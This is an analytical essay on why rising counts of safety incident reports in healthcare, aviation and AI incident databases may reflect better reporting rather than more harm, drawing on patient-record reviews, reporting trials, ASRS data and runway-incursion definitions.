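The most useful evidence on trends in harm itself comes from the United States. *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007. Nurses employed by the hospitals and nurses from outside searched the records with the Global Trigger Tool, and two physicians judged each suspected harm. The nurses read the records in random order, so a gradual change in their strictness could not be mistaken for a change in care.

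The hospitals' own nurses found 588 harms, or 25.1 per 100 admissions. After adjustment for the kinds of patients admitted, the rate of harm fell by 1% a year, a change that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of 6% a year to a rise of 4%, or from a drop of about a quarter to a rise of about a fifth over five years. The outside nurses found that preventable harm fell by 8% a year, a result just short of statistical significance. The United States put intense effort into patient safety during these years, but Landrigan and colleagues saw little sign that it had made care safer overall.

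Noel Eldridge and colleagues (2022) studied a hundred times as many patients and found clear improvement. Their study covered 244,542 adults in 3,156 hospitals from 2010 to 2019. The data came from the Medicare Patient Safety Monitoring System, a federal programme that checks medical records for particular kinds of harm, such as drug reactions, infections, pressure ulcers and falls. Adverse event rates dropped by 36% for heart attack patients, 31% for heart failure, 39% for pneumonia and 36% for major surgery, according to *Hospital care was getting safer before pandemic hit, study shows* in Becker's Hospital Review.

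A fifth group, patients with all other conditions, improved less. AmSECT, a professional society for heart-lung machine operators, reproduces the adjusted figures, which show a decline of 3% a year in this group and 5% to 7% in the other four. UConn Today's *JAMA Study* explains that the fifth group's improvement appeared only after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and other illnesses. An earlier study using the same monitoring system, summarised by AHRQ PSNet (2014), found that harm fell between 2005 and 2011 for patients with heart attack and heart failure.

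Differences in what was counted may explain some of the apparent conflict between Eldridge's results and the flat trends in North Carolina and the OIG reviews. Eldridge and colleagues counted events from a fixed list of 21 types, and hospitals had made special efforts to prevent several of them. The physicians in the other studies could count any harm they found. Hospitals could therefore have cut infections and falls by a third while other kinds of harm stayed level or grew.

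One American trend points the opposite way. Oura and Sajantila (2022) examined death certificates, and AHRQ PSNet's *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (2022) reports that deaths attributed to adverse events rose by nearly 16% a year from 2014 to 2019, a rate that doubles them in five years. But a death certificate is also a kind of report, because a doctor has to decide to name medical care as the underlying cause, and doctors may have become more willing to do so. Only 0.24% of deaths from 1999 to 2019 were recorded this way, so a small change in how doctors fill in certificates could double the figure.

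None of these studies covers England, whose hospitals, patients and payment system are different, so they can only indicate what size of change is plausible there. For harm alone to have doubled English incidents between 2010–11 and 2021–22, the harm rate would have had to roughly double too, unless the NHS had treated far more patients. The American reviewers, reading records over periods of five to ten years, found nothing close to a doubling. It is therefore much more likely that better reporting explains most of the English rise. But harm in England could have grown by 10% or 20% over the same years without showing up in the report counts.

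### When rising reports did signal danger

NHS England has good grounds for saying that report counts do not measure safety. But its 2022 commentary also treats growth in reports as a sign of "a constantly improving reporting culture". That is a factual claim about staff behaviour, and it needs separate evidence.

The official guidance on reading the figures makes this claim very hard to refute. Under that guidance, a rise or fall in reports does not mean that the NHS has become less or more safe. A trust with a low rate may be under-recording, and one with a high rate may be more open. Each statement is reasonable, but together they mean that no pattern of reports could count as a warning. If reports doubled because twice as many patients were being injured, the guidance would offer the same reassurance. The 2026 publication still explains why incidents have "increased year on year", though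 its total was no higher than a year before. If growth shows that the culture is improving, a flat year ought to raise the question of whether the improvement has stopped.

Reports of infection rose sharply during the pandemic, partly because patients faced a new danger, catching COVID-19 in hospital. The national patient safety team also contributed to the rise by reminding hospitals in October 2020 and March 2021 that these infections counted as incidents.

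Ambulance services are a clearer example. BBC's *Ambulance wait times endangering patients, doctors say* found that ambulance staff in England filed 551 serious safety reports between March 2021 and February 2022, up from 312 in the same months before the pandemic. Unexpected deaths among them rose from 78 to 201. At the West Midlands service, harmful incidents in April to June rose from 77 in 2019 to 262 in 2022. The service's nursing director thought much of the increase came from ambulances queueing to hand patients over to hospitals, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. At the East Midlands service, serious incidents rose from 38 to 71 in a year. Patient Safety Learning says half of those the service reported in February and early March 2022 involved long waits for an ambulance.

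Here, the response times that ambulance services record provided a second measurement that did not rely on anyone filing a report. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data to July 2022* (2022) shows that the average response to category 2 calls, which include suspected strokes and heart attacks, passed 59 minutes in July 2022. One patient in ten waited more than two hours, against a standard of 40 minutes. Over a year, handovers that took an hour or longer had risen from 26,000 to 46,000 a month. Reports of harm were rising because patients were waiting dangerously long.

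Serious ambulance incidents in the East Midlands nearly doubled between 2020–21 and 2021–22, but the increase was hardly visible in the national total. NHS England's figures show that ambulance incidents of every severity rose by 2.4% nationally, from 19,306 to 19,763. Anyone who noticed that small rise would have read that increases generally reflect a better reporting culture.

Defenders of the official reading can fairly point to the BBC's own caution that its figures depend on staff deciding to report, and that not every serious incident involved a delay. Crews who had read about delays in the news may have become more likely to report them. NHS England also does not rely on totals to find danger, since clinicians review each report of death or severe harm. In this case, response times established that the service was failing. Without them, a sceptic could have attributed the extra reports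 to greater openness.

Even so, the reply concedes that a rise in reports can signal a real problem. The ambulance figures also suggest that serious harm was badly under-reported even as reports of it rose. AACE estimated that handover delays exposed more than 4,000 patients to potential severe harm in July 2022 alone, over seven times the number of serious reports that ambulance staff filed in the whole year to February. However, the estimate covers potential rather than actual harm, and AACE had an interest in drawing attention to hospital queues.

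## Trials and rule changes that altered reporting

Deliberate changes to how staff report, made on a known date, give better evidence that reporting can change independently of harm than comparisons between hospitals or years, where the two may change together. If reports jump within months of a new form, a sudden decline in care is an unlikely explanation. But few studies of these changes had a comparison group, so most can't rule out other causes from the same months.

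### A controlled trial in South Australia

In mid-2003, researchers began a trial in six South Australian hospitals. They introduced a package of measures in ten units for 40 weeks and compared those units with ten similar ones. They randomised the units in the two regional hospitals, but matched units by type in the four city hospitals because they had trouble recruiting there.

Staff in the ten intervention units received a manual and saw posters on what to report. A one-page form replaced the old three-page one, and a nurse took reports by telephone day and night. Some staff believed that nurse managers used reports against them, so reports now went first to the hospital's patient safety manager. Staff learned through newsletters and meetings what had resulted from their reports.

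After allowing for differences at the start, inpatient units with the package gained 60 more reports per 10,000 occupied bed days than the control units (95% confidence interval 24 to 97). Emergency departments gained 40 more per 10,000 attendances (17 to 62). These effects are large, given that the researchers had planned the trial assuming a control rate of about 100 reports per 10,000 bed days. They could not show an improvement in intensive care, where they had been unable to give the 200 nurses and 40 doctors much training or feedback.

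Reports also doubled in the medical and surgical control units. Some staff worked in both kinds of unit and may have brought the new habits with them. The state was also training hospitals to investigate incidents at the time. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the package with growth that was happening anyway.

Reports of falls doubled in the intervention units, but their share of all reports dropped from 36% to 24%. Reports of everything else must therefore have grown to about three and a half times their earlier number. In England, too, most of the growth came from incidents other than falls.

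The researchers did not measure harm in either group, so it can't be ruled out as the explanation. But for harm to explain the result, care would have had to worsen more in the intervention units than in the control units just as the posters went up, which is hard to believe.

### Why staff report or stay silent

The researchers had based the package on a survey of 773 doctors and nurses and on group interviews. Many doctors did not know what to report or how, and staff largely saw reporting as the nurses' job. Staff also named fear of discipline, lack of time and lack of feedback as barriers.

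Fear of blame is still common. The charity Patient Safety Learning analysed the NHS Staff Survey 2025, which 729,423 people answered. About 86% agreed that their organisation encourages staff to report errors, near misses and incidents, but 41% could not say that it treats the people involved fairly. Both figures have hardly changed in four years, although the number of incidents reported in England grew by about 8% a year for part of that time. The survey answers show no sign of a more open culture that would explain this growth. Easier software or firmer instructions could have raised reporting without changing how staff felt.

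Reporting also takes time. *10,000 Good Catches* (Crandall, Almuhanna and colleagues, 2018) describes a campaign to double reports in three years at Children's National, a paediatric health system in Washington, D.C. Removing required fields and simplifying menus helped cut the median time to file a report from 11 minutes 42 seconds to 8 minutes 3 seconds. Weekly reports rose from 85 to 227. At those speeds, the time staff spent on reports rose from roughly 17 hours a week to 30, so even an efficient system needs managers who will fund the staff time.

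Confidentiality lets staff report without exposing themselves to colleagues or managers. Across English hospital trusts, Howell and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.17) between reporting rates and staff's belief that reports stay confidential. Anonymous systems let staff report without giving a name. In the South Australian trial, staff used anonymity more for incidents that tended to implicate line managers. But anonymity may matter less once staff trust the system. At Children's National, anonymous reports fell from 52% to 16% of all reports, while the total number of reports more than doubled.

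Feedback gives staff a reason to report. In South Australia, doctors in the three units that held at least three feedback sessions filed more reports than doctors in the other seven units combined. It had been hard to get doctors to attend sessions in those other units, so doctors in the three units may simply have been interested already. In the NHS survey, 39% of staff did not agree that they receive feedback about changes made in response to reports.

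Senior doctors in particular worry about legal exposure, according to the South Australian survey. In the trial's education sessions, staff learned that federal law protected information in the reporting system from disclosure, but doctors filed only 5% of the reports. The trial can't show whether the legal reassurance had any effect, because staff received it together with the new forms, training and feedback. People who report incidents in American aviation have had stronger legal protection.

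### Penalties for recorded harm

Financial incentives can lower reported counts. In 2008 Medicare limited extra payments to hospitals for treating certain complications it considered reasonably preventable, including infections from catheters. It relied on hospitals' own billing codes to determine whether a condition was present on admission or arose during the stay. A hospital could avoid the penalty by preventing infections or by recording them as present on admission.

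After the policy, coding seems to have changed more than harm did. A study of more than 65 million Medicare patients from 2007 to 2011 found a significant increase in catheter infections coded as present on admission after the policy took effect, according to a summary in OR Manager, a publication for operating theatre managers. Infection Control Today's *CMS Policy to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Conditions Had Minimal Impact* (2018) adds that hospitals used the penalised codes far less often than national estimates of infection would predict. Earlier research had also found that the policy did little to reduce infections.

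The policy gave hospitals a reason to check new patients more carefully, which would uncover infections that patients already had when they arrived. The increase in infections coded as present on admission therefore doesn't prove that hospitals were cheating.

Differences between states provide a better test. *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, by Hamsa Bastani, Joel Goh and Mohsen Bayati, compares states that have strict rules on reporting adverse events with states that have much weaker ones. In states with weak rules, hospitals reported fewer infections acquired in hospital and more infections present on admission, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study shows hospitals misreport HAIs to avoid penalties*. Relabelling hospital-acquired infections as present on admission would explain both differences, while better care would explain only the first.

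The researchers estimated that hospitals miscode more than 10,000 infections a year, at an added cost of $200 million. They accept that some of the miscoding may be unintentional. Patients may also differ between states in ways that billing data do not show, so the estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), hospitals with higher reported infection rates may be the better ones, because they are more truthful and may have higher standards of care. If so, Medicare penalties based on those rates would fall on the wrong hospitals.

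### More scans, more blood clots

Surveillance bias can also make a hospital look worse because its doctors look harder for harm. For example, doctors usually need a scan to confirm a blood clot after surgery, so a hospital that scans more patients can find more clots.

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues examined 954,926 Medicare patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into quarters by how often each scanned for clots. Per 1,000 patients, the lowest quarter did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the highest did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Clot rates rose steadily across the four groups, even after adjustment for patients' risk.

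Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality also had higher recorded clot rates. The quarter of hospitals with the highest quality scores gave patients the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than the lowest quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), but their recorded clot rate was a third higher (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). Someone choosing a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to avoid those that gave preventive treatment more often.

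These are still correlations, and doctors at some hospitals may scan more because their patients really do have more clots. If so, a scan should be about as likely to find a clot at any hospital. But dividing clots by scans gives about 16 clots per 100 scans in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least and about eight in the quarter that scanned most. The extra scans therefore seem to have gone to patients with weaker signs of a clot, as surveillance bias would predict. This calculation is rough, since one patient may have several scans and the clot rates are adjusted figures.

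If scanning accounts for the whole difference, a hospital that moved from the lowest quarter to the highest would record 2.7 times as many clots, even if no more patients developed one and staff filed no more incident reports. Record reviews have the same weakness, because a reviewer can't find a clot in the notes if nobody scanned for it.

### How one campaign changed a hospital's total

A count can also jump because a hospital asks staff to report something they used to leave out. Children's Hospital in Seattle ran a programme between 1999 and 2002 to improve the labelling of laboratory specimens. It encouraged staff to file an incident report whenever a specimen had no label or the wrong one, or a patient lacked an identification bracelet. Taylor, Brownstein and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of an Anonymous System to Report Medical Errors in Pediatric Inpatients*, later read the reports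 from two of its units for the same three months of each year. Their figures give these rates per 100 patient-days:

| Spring of | All reported errors | Specimen labelling | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.70 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| 2000 | 3.06 | 1.14 | 1.92 |
| 2001 | 2.54 | 1.02 | 1.52 |
| 2002 | 2.33 | 0.93 | 1.40 |

The total rose by more than a third between 1999 and 2002, and specimen reports account for all of the increase. Reports of other errors rose in 2000 but returned to their earlier level by 2002. Specimen reports tripled during a programme meant to reduce mislabelling, and Taylor and colleagues describe many of the events as extremely trivial. A manager who saw only the first column might have thought care had deteriorated badly in 2000 and never fully recovered.

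The same reports complicated Taylor and colleagues' test of an anonymous computer system for reporting errors. In spring 2003 they trained doctors and nurses in the two units to use the system and asked them to report errors through it. Staff reported 2.41 errors per 100 patient-days. This was 54% more than the previous four years' average of 1.56 with specimen reports excluded, but almost the same as the average of 2.40 with them included.

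Excluding the specimen reports was reasonable because laboratory workers had filed most of them, and the new system was for the units' own doctors and nurses, who filed none. But the study's conclusion depends entirely on that choice. The 54% also combines the effects of anonymity and training. Near misses rose from 13% to 25% of reported errors, so the system changed what staff reported as well as how much.

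A new duty to report can have a larger effect. OR Manager describes a study of anaesthesia for children in which entering incident data became mandatory. The researchers also interviewed anaesthetists about what stopped them from reporting, and the hospital responded with training and feedback. Reports rose from 149 to 387 per 10,000 anaesthetics. A larger number of operations cannot explain a rise in this rate, but the rate does not show how much of the rise came from the new duty and how much from the training.

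### How far a count can move

Other hospitals and clinics have reported even larger increases. *Medical error reporting software program development* (Unal and Intepeler, 2020) describes replacing written reports with an anonymous web-based system in a hospital's paediatric units. *Anonymous, non-punitive error reporting can boost reporting frequency* (Becker's ASC Review) describes a paediatric practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, that promised not to punish staff for what they reported.

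| Source | Before | After | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 1.56 errors per 100 patient-days | 2.41 | 1.5 |
| Crandall and colleagues | 4,668 reports a year | 10,971 | 2.4 |
| OR Manager | 149 reports per 10,000 anaesthetics | 387 | 2.6 |
| Unal and Intepeler | medication error reports | up 234% | 3.3 |
| Becker's ASC Review | 5 reports in a year | 216 in two and a half years | 17 |

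The last figure mostly reflects how little the practice had recorded before. The other figures suggest that a determined effort can multiply reports by 1.5 to just over 3 within a few years. The AI Incident Database's growth factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025 is modest by comparison, though a news-based database works very differently from a hospital's reporting system.

These studies probably exaggerate what a typical campaign achieves, because hospitals have little reason to publish the results of failed campaigns. None of the five had a separate control group, and reports doubled in the South Australian control wards, which didn't get the package. Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, a systematic review, accepted only randomised trials, controlled before-and-after studies and studies that tracked reports over time. It found four, none of them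 randomised, and reporting rose significantly in two. The reviewers judged the evidence too weak to guide practice. So reports can rise a great deal after such a change, but they may not.

A large number of reports does not show that a system captures most of the harm. *Effect of an anonymous reporting system* (2007) describes an anonymous system in a paediatric intensive care unit, where bedside staff also rated how badly each patient had been harmed. It concludes that the system captured near misses and harm effectively. A record review would be needed to work out what share of the harm it captured.

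Larsen, Donaldson and colleagues (2007), in *Preventable harm occurring to critically ill children*, reviewed the charts of 259 patients in a paediatric intensive care unit and found 19 preventable adverse events per 100 patient-days. In Seattle's infant intensive care unit, staff using the anonymous system reported about three errors per 100 patient-days, including near misses. The hospitals and definitions differ, so the comparison is approximate. But if harm was about as common in Seattle, reports there could have grown another sixfold without any increase in harm.

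The South Australian researchers, Crandall and colleagues, and Taylor and colleagues did not review records both before and after the change, so they can't tell whether harm stayed level while reports rose. Harm may even have fallen, since hospitals encourage reporting to prevent future accidents. If it did, capture probability grew proportionally more than the counts did.

A single change in reporting also tends to raise a count only once. In Seattle, specimen reports jumped from 17% of reported errors to 37% in a year and then stayed near 40%. Better reporting can raise counts year after year only if something keeps improving it, such as new hospitals joining, wider definitions or repeated campaigns. Anyone who attributes a long rise to better reporting should be able to identify those changes and their dates.

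## Aviation reporting and the medical systems modelled on it

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of mistakes, hazards and near misses from people who work in American aviation. NASA has run it since April 1976, and other fields, including healthcare, have copied it. Reports have increased more than twentyfold since the early years. Unlike most hospitals, aviation also has good counts of accidents and flights to compare with the reports.

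The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

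### How the system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's certificate, so it expected few pilots to report their own mistakes to it. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 on the case for confidential reporting, explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports.

The FAA also offers limited immunity. If someone breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must also have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no violation in the previous five years. This immunity gives people a stronger reason to report violations than to report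 hazards that involved no violation. The FAA accepts that some people file mainly to reduce their own culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as an error on a chart, they can alert whoever is able to correct it. They may also call the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

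Removing identities from reports protects the people who file them but makes the system harder to check. The federal reviewers of Medicare patients could ask a hospital whether it had a particular injury on file. That kind of check is hard when reports no longer identify the people or companies involved.

Reports also outnumber incidents. Immunity covers only the person who files, so a captain and a first officer who make a mistake together must each send a report to be protected, as the trade publication AIN (2007) explained. NASA combines reports of the same event into one database record, but its intake figures include every report. In a separate programme for charter operators, for example, the Air Charter Safety Foundation received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, or 1.4 per event, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*.

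### Why the number of reports has grown

NASA received 1,357 reports in the summer quarter of 1977. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in September 2025, the agency expected about 126,000 a year.

| Period | Reports | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 1977 | 1,357 | 452 |
| 2014 | 90,100 | 7,508 |
| 2019 | 107,879 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 65,656 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 106,087 | 8,841 |
| 2025 (NASA's upper estimate) | 126,000 | 10,500 |
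| February 2026 | 8,846 | 8,846 |

Much of the growth may come from a change in how reports arrive. In the 2025 estimate, airlines forward 107,100 of the 126,000 reports (85%), and individuals submit the other 18,900 directly. Airline staff fill in the airline's own safety form, and the airline sends selected parts of it to NASA electronically. When an airline starts doing this, all its eligible reports can enter NASA's total at once, even if its staff write no more than before.

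Walsh reports in *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* that NASA called the increase in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture" and pointed to a 52% rise over 2020. But the pandemic had grounded many flights in 2020. In the presentation *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the system's director, Hooey (2021), attributed the 2020 fall in reports to the reduction in flying. The return of those flights could explain the later rise equally well, and the final total for 2023 was still 2% below the 2019 total.

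A fall in reports is no easier to interpret than a rise. When reports to the charter operators' programme dipped in 2025, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that fewer employees were taking part. AIN (2025) said lower participation could be the more likely reason, since NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. In its annual overview, the foundation still called the decline an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, though it promised to check for "reporting fatigue". If organisations credit rises to openness, as NHS England tends to do, and falls to safety, they will never interpret a change in the number of reports as a sign that safety has worsened.

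NASA's own paper on confidential reporting is more careful, warning that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events behind them, although people sometimes treat them as one. The FAA advises against using ASRS data to determine trends in general, because people differ in whether they know about the system, how motivated they are to use it and how serious they think an event was. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, thought its value lay in the stories people told, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events".

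The public database is even more selective because, according to NASA, analysts choose which reports to include based on their safety content. A trend in that database could therefore reflect what the analysts found interesting.

### What aviation can measure without voluntary reports

Aviation's best measure of safety is the accident rate. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* notes that Congress has charged the agency with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States. A serious crash is also very hard to hide, so its capture probability is close to 1. The industry knows how much flying takes place, so it can divide accidents by departures or flight hours. Since exposure and capture are known, the harm rate is the only unknown in the identity.

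The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents worldwide on 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. In 2024 it counted 54 on 37.9 million flights, or 1.42 per million. The charter foundation says accidents in both commercial aviation and general aviation, which is mostly private flying, declined over 20 years while flight hours rose.

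These figures are easy to interpret but slow to show a change. The difference between 54 accidents and 51 could easily be chance, and the 2025 rate was slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. Only eight of the 51 were fatal. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) says that fatal accidents on major airlines are too rare to show quickly whether a new procedure or new equipment has made flying safer.

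The Council found no proof that changes in the rate of any less serious event predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents, although analysts would like to use near misses as an earlier warning. Inferring the trend in near misses from the accident rate is equally risky, since near misses could increase for years before one ended in a crash. A steady accident rate is therefore much weaker evidence about the events reported to NASA than about accidents.

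Flight data recorders fill part of this gap. Since the 1990s, several airlines have routinely copied data from the recorders on their aircraft and searched it for particular events. Every flight by a properly equipped aircraft can supply data, whether or not the pilots noticed anything wrong. If pilots file twice as many reports of approaches flown too fast, but the recorders show the same number of fast approaches per thousand landings as before, reporting has improved. A doubling in the recorded rate as well would mean that the flying has got worse.

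Flight recorder data are aviation's closest equivalent to a review of hospital records, and they are better in one respect, because nobody has to write anything down. The FAA notes that comparisons with recorder data often show that even senior pilots misjudged how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. But most private aircraft have no recorder, and the data do not show what the pilot was trying to do.

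NASA also surveyed pilots, through the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, to estimate how often safety problems occurred and to track changes in those rates over time. According to CBS News, a source told the Associated Press that the pilots' answers implied at least twice as many runway incursions, bird strikes and near collisions in the air as the official numbers showed.

The survey was a poor benchmark. Pilots seemed to round their answers when they couldn't remember exact numbers. In one case, 240 pilots reported landing a total of 928 times while another aircraft was on or crossing the runway, but fewer than a tenth of them accounted for more than half of the total, and one reported 100. The National Academies recommended against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. NASA had hoped to make the survey permanent, but *Aviation Safety* (2009), by GAO, the US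 Congress's audit office, records that the project never met its goals and was curtailed in 2007. Aviation still lacks a reliable second measurement of near misses that recorders can't detect.

### A wider definition of "runway incursion"

A runway incursion happens when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission or by mistake. In October 2007, the FAA adopted an international definition that covered these events even if no other aircraft, vehicle or pedestrian was involved. The Department of Transportation expected the change to triple the number of recorded incursions.

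Over the previous four fiscal years, the FAA (2008) had recorded an average of 5.5 incursions per million takeoffs and landings. With nearly 30 million flights a year, each with a takeoff and a landing, that comes to about 330 incursions a year. Tripling would take the total to about 1,000 even if pilots and controllers made no more mistakes than before.

The change did not affect the definitions of the two most serious categories, A and B, in which aircraft narrowly avoid a collision or come close enough to risk one. The FAA counted 31 of these in fiscal 2006, 24 in 2007 and 25 in 2008. Someone looking only at the total would have thought there was a safety crisis, even though the number of serious incursions hardly changed. The FAA had already been tracking the minor events as "surface incidents", according to AIN (2007), so an analyst could reclassify the older events and compare both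 periods under one definition.

Even the count of serious incursions was briefly misleading. GAO (2008) told Congress that it had fallen from 24 in fiscal 2007 to 23 in fiscal 2008, although the rate per million takeoffs and landings had risen. But the 2008 figure ran only to 16 September, and by the end of the month the year's count had reached 25, one more than in fiscal 2007.

The new definition cannot explain growth after 2008. *Airport runway incidents have risen but serious close calls have decreased* (Maile and Kelly, 2023) reported at least 1,633 incursions for 2022. In fiscal 2024 the total was 1,758, while serious incursions fell to nine. In its runway safety report for 2013–14, the FAA attributed an increase in total incursions partly to a better reporting culture, and said automated systems and other reporting efforts had uncovered more hazards.

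That explanation is plausible because minor incursions are easy to miss. Jackman (2019), in *Reporting Culture*, points out that a plane running off a runway or landing on the wrong one is hard to overlook, while an incursion without consequences may go unnoticed. Better detection would therefore add mainly minor events. But officials also judge how serious each incursion was, and a gradual change in their judgments could explain some of the divergence.

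The FAA has defended this reading against its auditors. The Department of Transportation's inspector general argued that the agency could not tell whether its safety measures worked, because reported incursions had risen after a safety forum. The FAA replied that the auditors had to take new voluntary reporting programmes into account. Those programmes could explain why reports rose, but they don't show that the measures worked. The FAA had better evidence from a group of locations where it had dealt with confusing runway layouts. They had 227 layout-related incursions before the work and none afterwards. More complete reporting could not have caused that fall, although a fair comparison also needs periods of similar length.

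Ryan (2026), in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, reports that total runway incursions fell by about 1% while serious ones rose by 44%. The FAA notice gave only the percentage, but Ryan calculates that serious incursions rose from nine to 13. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, the counts for two years would differ by at least this much about half the time. The risk may have risen, and the four additional near-collisions are worth investigating individually, but the count alone is very weak evidence of a trend.

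### Bringing the model into medicine

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, was an early supporter of the aviation model. NASA ran a similar Patient Safety Reporting System for these hospitals, so that staff could report to an outside body with no authority over them. This removes one reason not to report, fear of one's own managers, which the South Australian trial also addressed.

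Hospital staff cannot report harm they do not recognise, even to an independent recipient, and this is the main reason to doubt that aviation's success will carry over to hospitals. Airlines have about one accident in 760,000 flights, and everyone knows when one has happened. Reviewers found harm in a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients, and staff could not always distinguish it from the patient's disease.

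Supporters of the model can reply that this compares the wrong things. The ASRS collects near misses and hazards, which are common and easy to overlook in aviation too. It does not exist to count accidents, and its immunity does not cover them. One clear report of two drugs with confusingly similar labels can lead a hospital to separate them, even if nobody knows how often staff have mixed them up. Some hospital events, such as falls and mislabelled specimens, are also about as clear-cut as a plane on the wrong runway.

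The reply is convincing about learning from mistakes, but it doesn't help anyone interpret a rising number of reports. Aviation is better able to interpret a rise because it has accident investigations, flight counts and data recorders. A hospital doesn't gain these by adopting a confidential reporting form, and its nearest substitutes are admission counts and record reviews.

Both situations can arise on a single air ambulance flight. If the helicopter crashes, federal investigators will record it. If a patient on board gets worse after receiving the wrong dose of a drug, the event is counted only if the crew notice the error, suspect that it caused the decline, and report it. The two kinds of harm can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to be counted. Accident statistics for these flights don't measure the quality of care. Estimating how much of the clinical harm crews report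 would require a review of patient records, like those done in hospitals.

### When a rising count can be interpreted

A rising count is meaningful only if it covers the same things throughout. The definition has to stay fixed, or analysts have to apply any new one to the old events, as the FAA's records allowed. They also need to count incidents separately from reports and know when new sources joined. If NASA published separate yearly counts of forwarded and direct reports, readers could see how much of the growth in reports came from airlines forwarding forms their staff were already writing.

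Interpreting report counts requires exposure data, such as the number of flights, for the same population. Flights and ASRS reports both fell in 2020. Without the flight data, the drop in reports would look like people had become much less willing to report. Worldwide accident rates are only a rough comparison for American reports, because the two cover different flights.

Analysts then need some idea of what share of events gets recorded. They can track a kind of event that almost always gets recorded, such as fatal crashes, or use a source that doesn't depend on people filing reports, such as a flight data recorder or a record review. One check shows how complete the count is at one time, but explaining a rise requires at least two, made in the same way, because the share recorded may have changed in between. The checks also have to cover the kind of event being studied, since complete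 records of crashes don't show whether pilots are misunderstanding controllers more often.

Finally, there must be enough events to distinguish a change from chance, but the events with the most complete records tend to be the rarest. Nine serious incursions are too few to support a yearly trend. The 126,000 voluntary reports are plentiful, but the probability that an event gets reported is unknown and changing. Combining several years of serious events helps, but it delays the detection of a change. Among AI systems, self-driving cars come closest to meeting these conditions, because US regulators require companies to report crashes.

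## How cases enter AI incident databases

Apart from crashes of self-driving cars, most AI harms enter the public record only if someone writes about them and someone else adds the article to a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that each case must pass, from whether anyone detects the harm to whether it fits the database's scope. Some kinds of harm are far more likely to pass these filters than others.

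### One death and one wrong payment

Suppose an American man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. People will notice his death, but they may not learn of the chatbot's part in it unless a relative unlocks his phone and reads the messages. The family then has to tell a lawyer or a reporter, which many families would rather not do. Once an English-language newspaper has run the story, the case will probably enter a database, since an alleged link between a chatbot and a death is clearly within scope.

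Suppose a scoring system wrongly cuts a disabled woman's benefit by a small amount each month. She may assume the new figure is correct. Even if she doubts it, the letter telling her about the change may not mention an algorithm, and the agency may have recorded the result but not the reasons for it. She probably has no lawyer, and the agency gains nothing by publicising the mistake. A local paper might cover the case as a story about bureaucracy, which a search for news about AI would miss.

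The percentages below are invented to show how the losses multiply. Each is the share of cases reaching a filter that pass it.

| Filter | Chatbot death | Benefit error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 30% |
| Attribution to AI | 60% | 20% |
| Recording | 90% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 80% | 10% |
| Capture by the database | 90% | 30% |
| Fit with its scope | 95% | 80% |
| **All six** | **35%** | **0.07%** |

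No single filter removes more than 40% of the deaths, but together they keep almost two thirds out of the database. Only about one in 1,400 benefit errors gets in, so a death is nearly 500 times as likely to appear. A reader would therefore learn very little about which harm is more common by comparing the two counts.

Mengesha and colleagues list shocking chatbot outputs and fatal self-driving crashes among the events most likely to appear in incident databases. Their example of an unlikely one is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, and that someone eventually replaces without ever naming the problem. But the AI Incident Database (AIID) does list facial-verification failures that reportedly disrupted access to social grants in South Africa, a problem people notice more easily than a payment that is slightly too small.

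Companies could supply much of the missing information. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that several corporations were setting up teams to respond to AI incidents. These teams presumably create records, which help outsiders only if companies release them. The AIID tried to encourage disclosure by publishing responses from developers and deployers next to the news reports, a practice it borrowed from cybersecurity. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AIID had collected very few official responses.

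### Human editors and automated extraction

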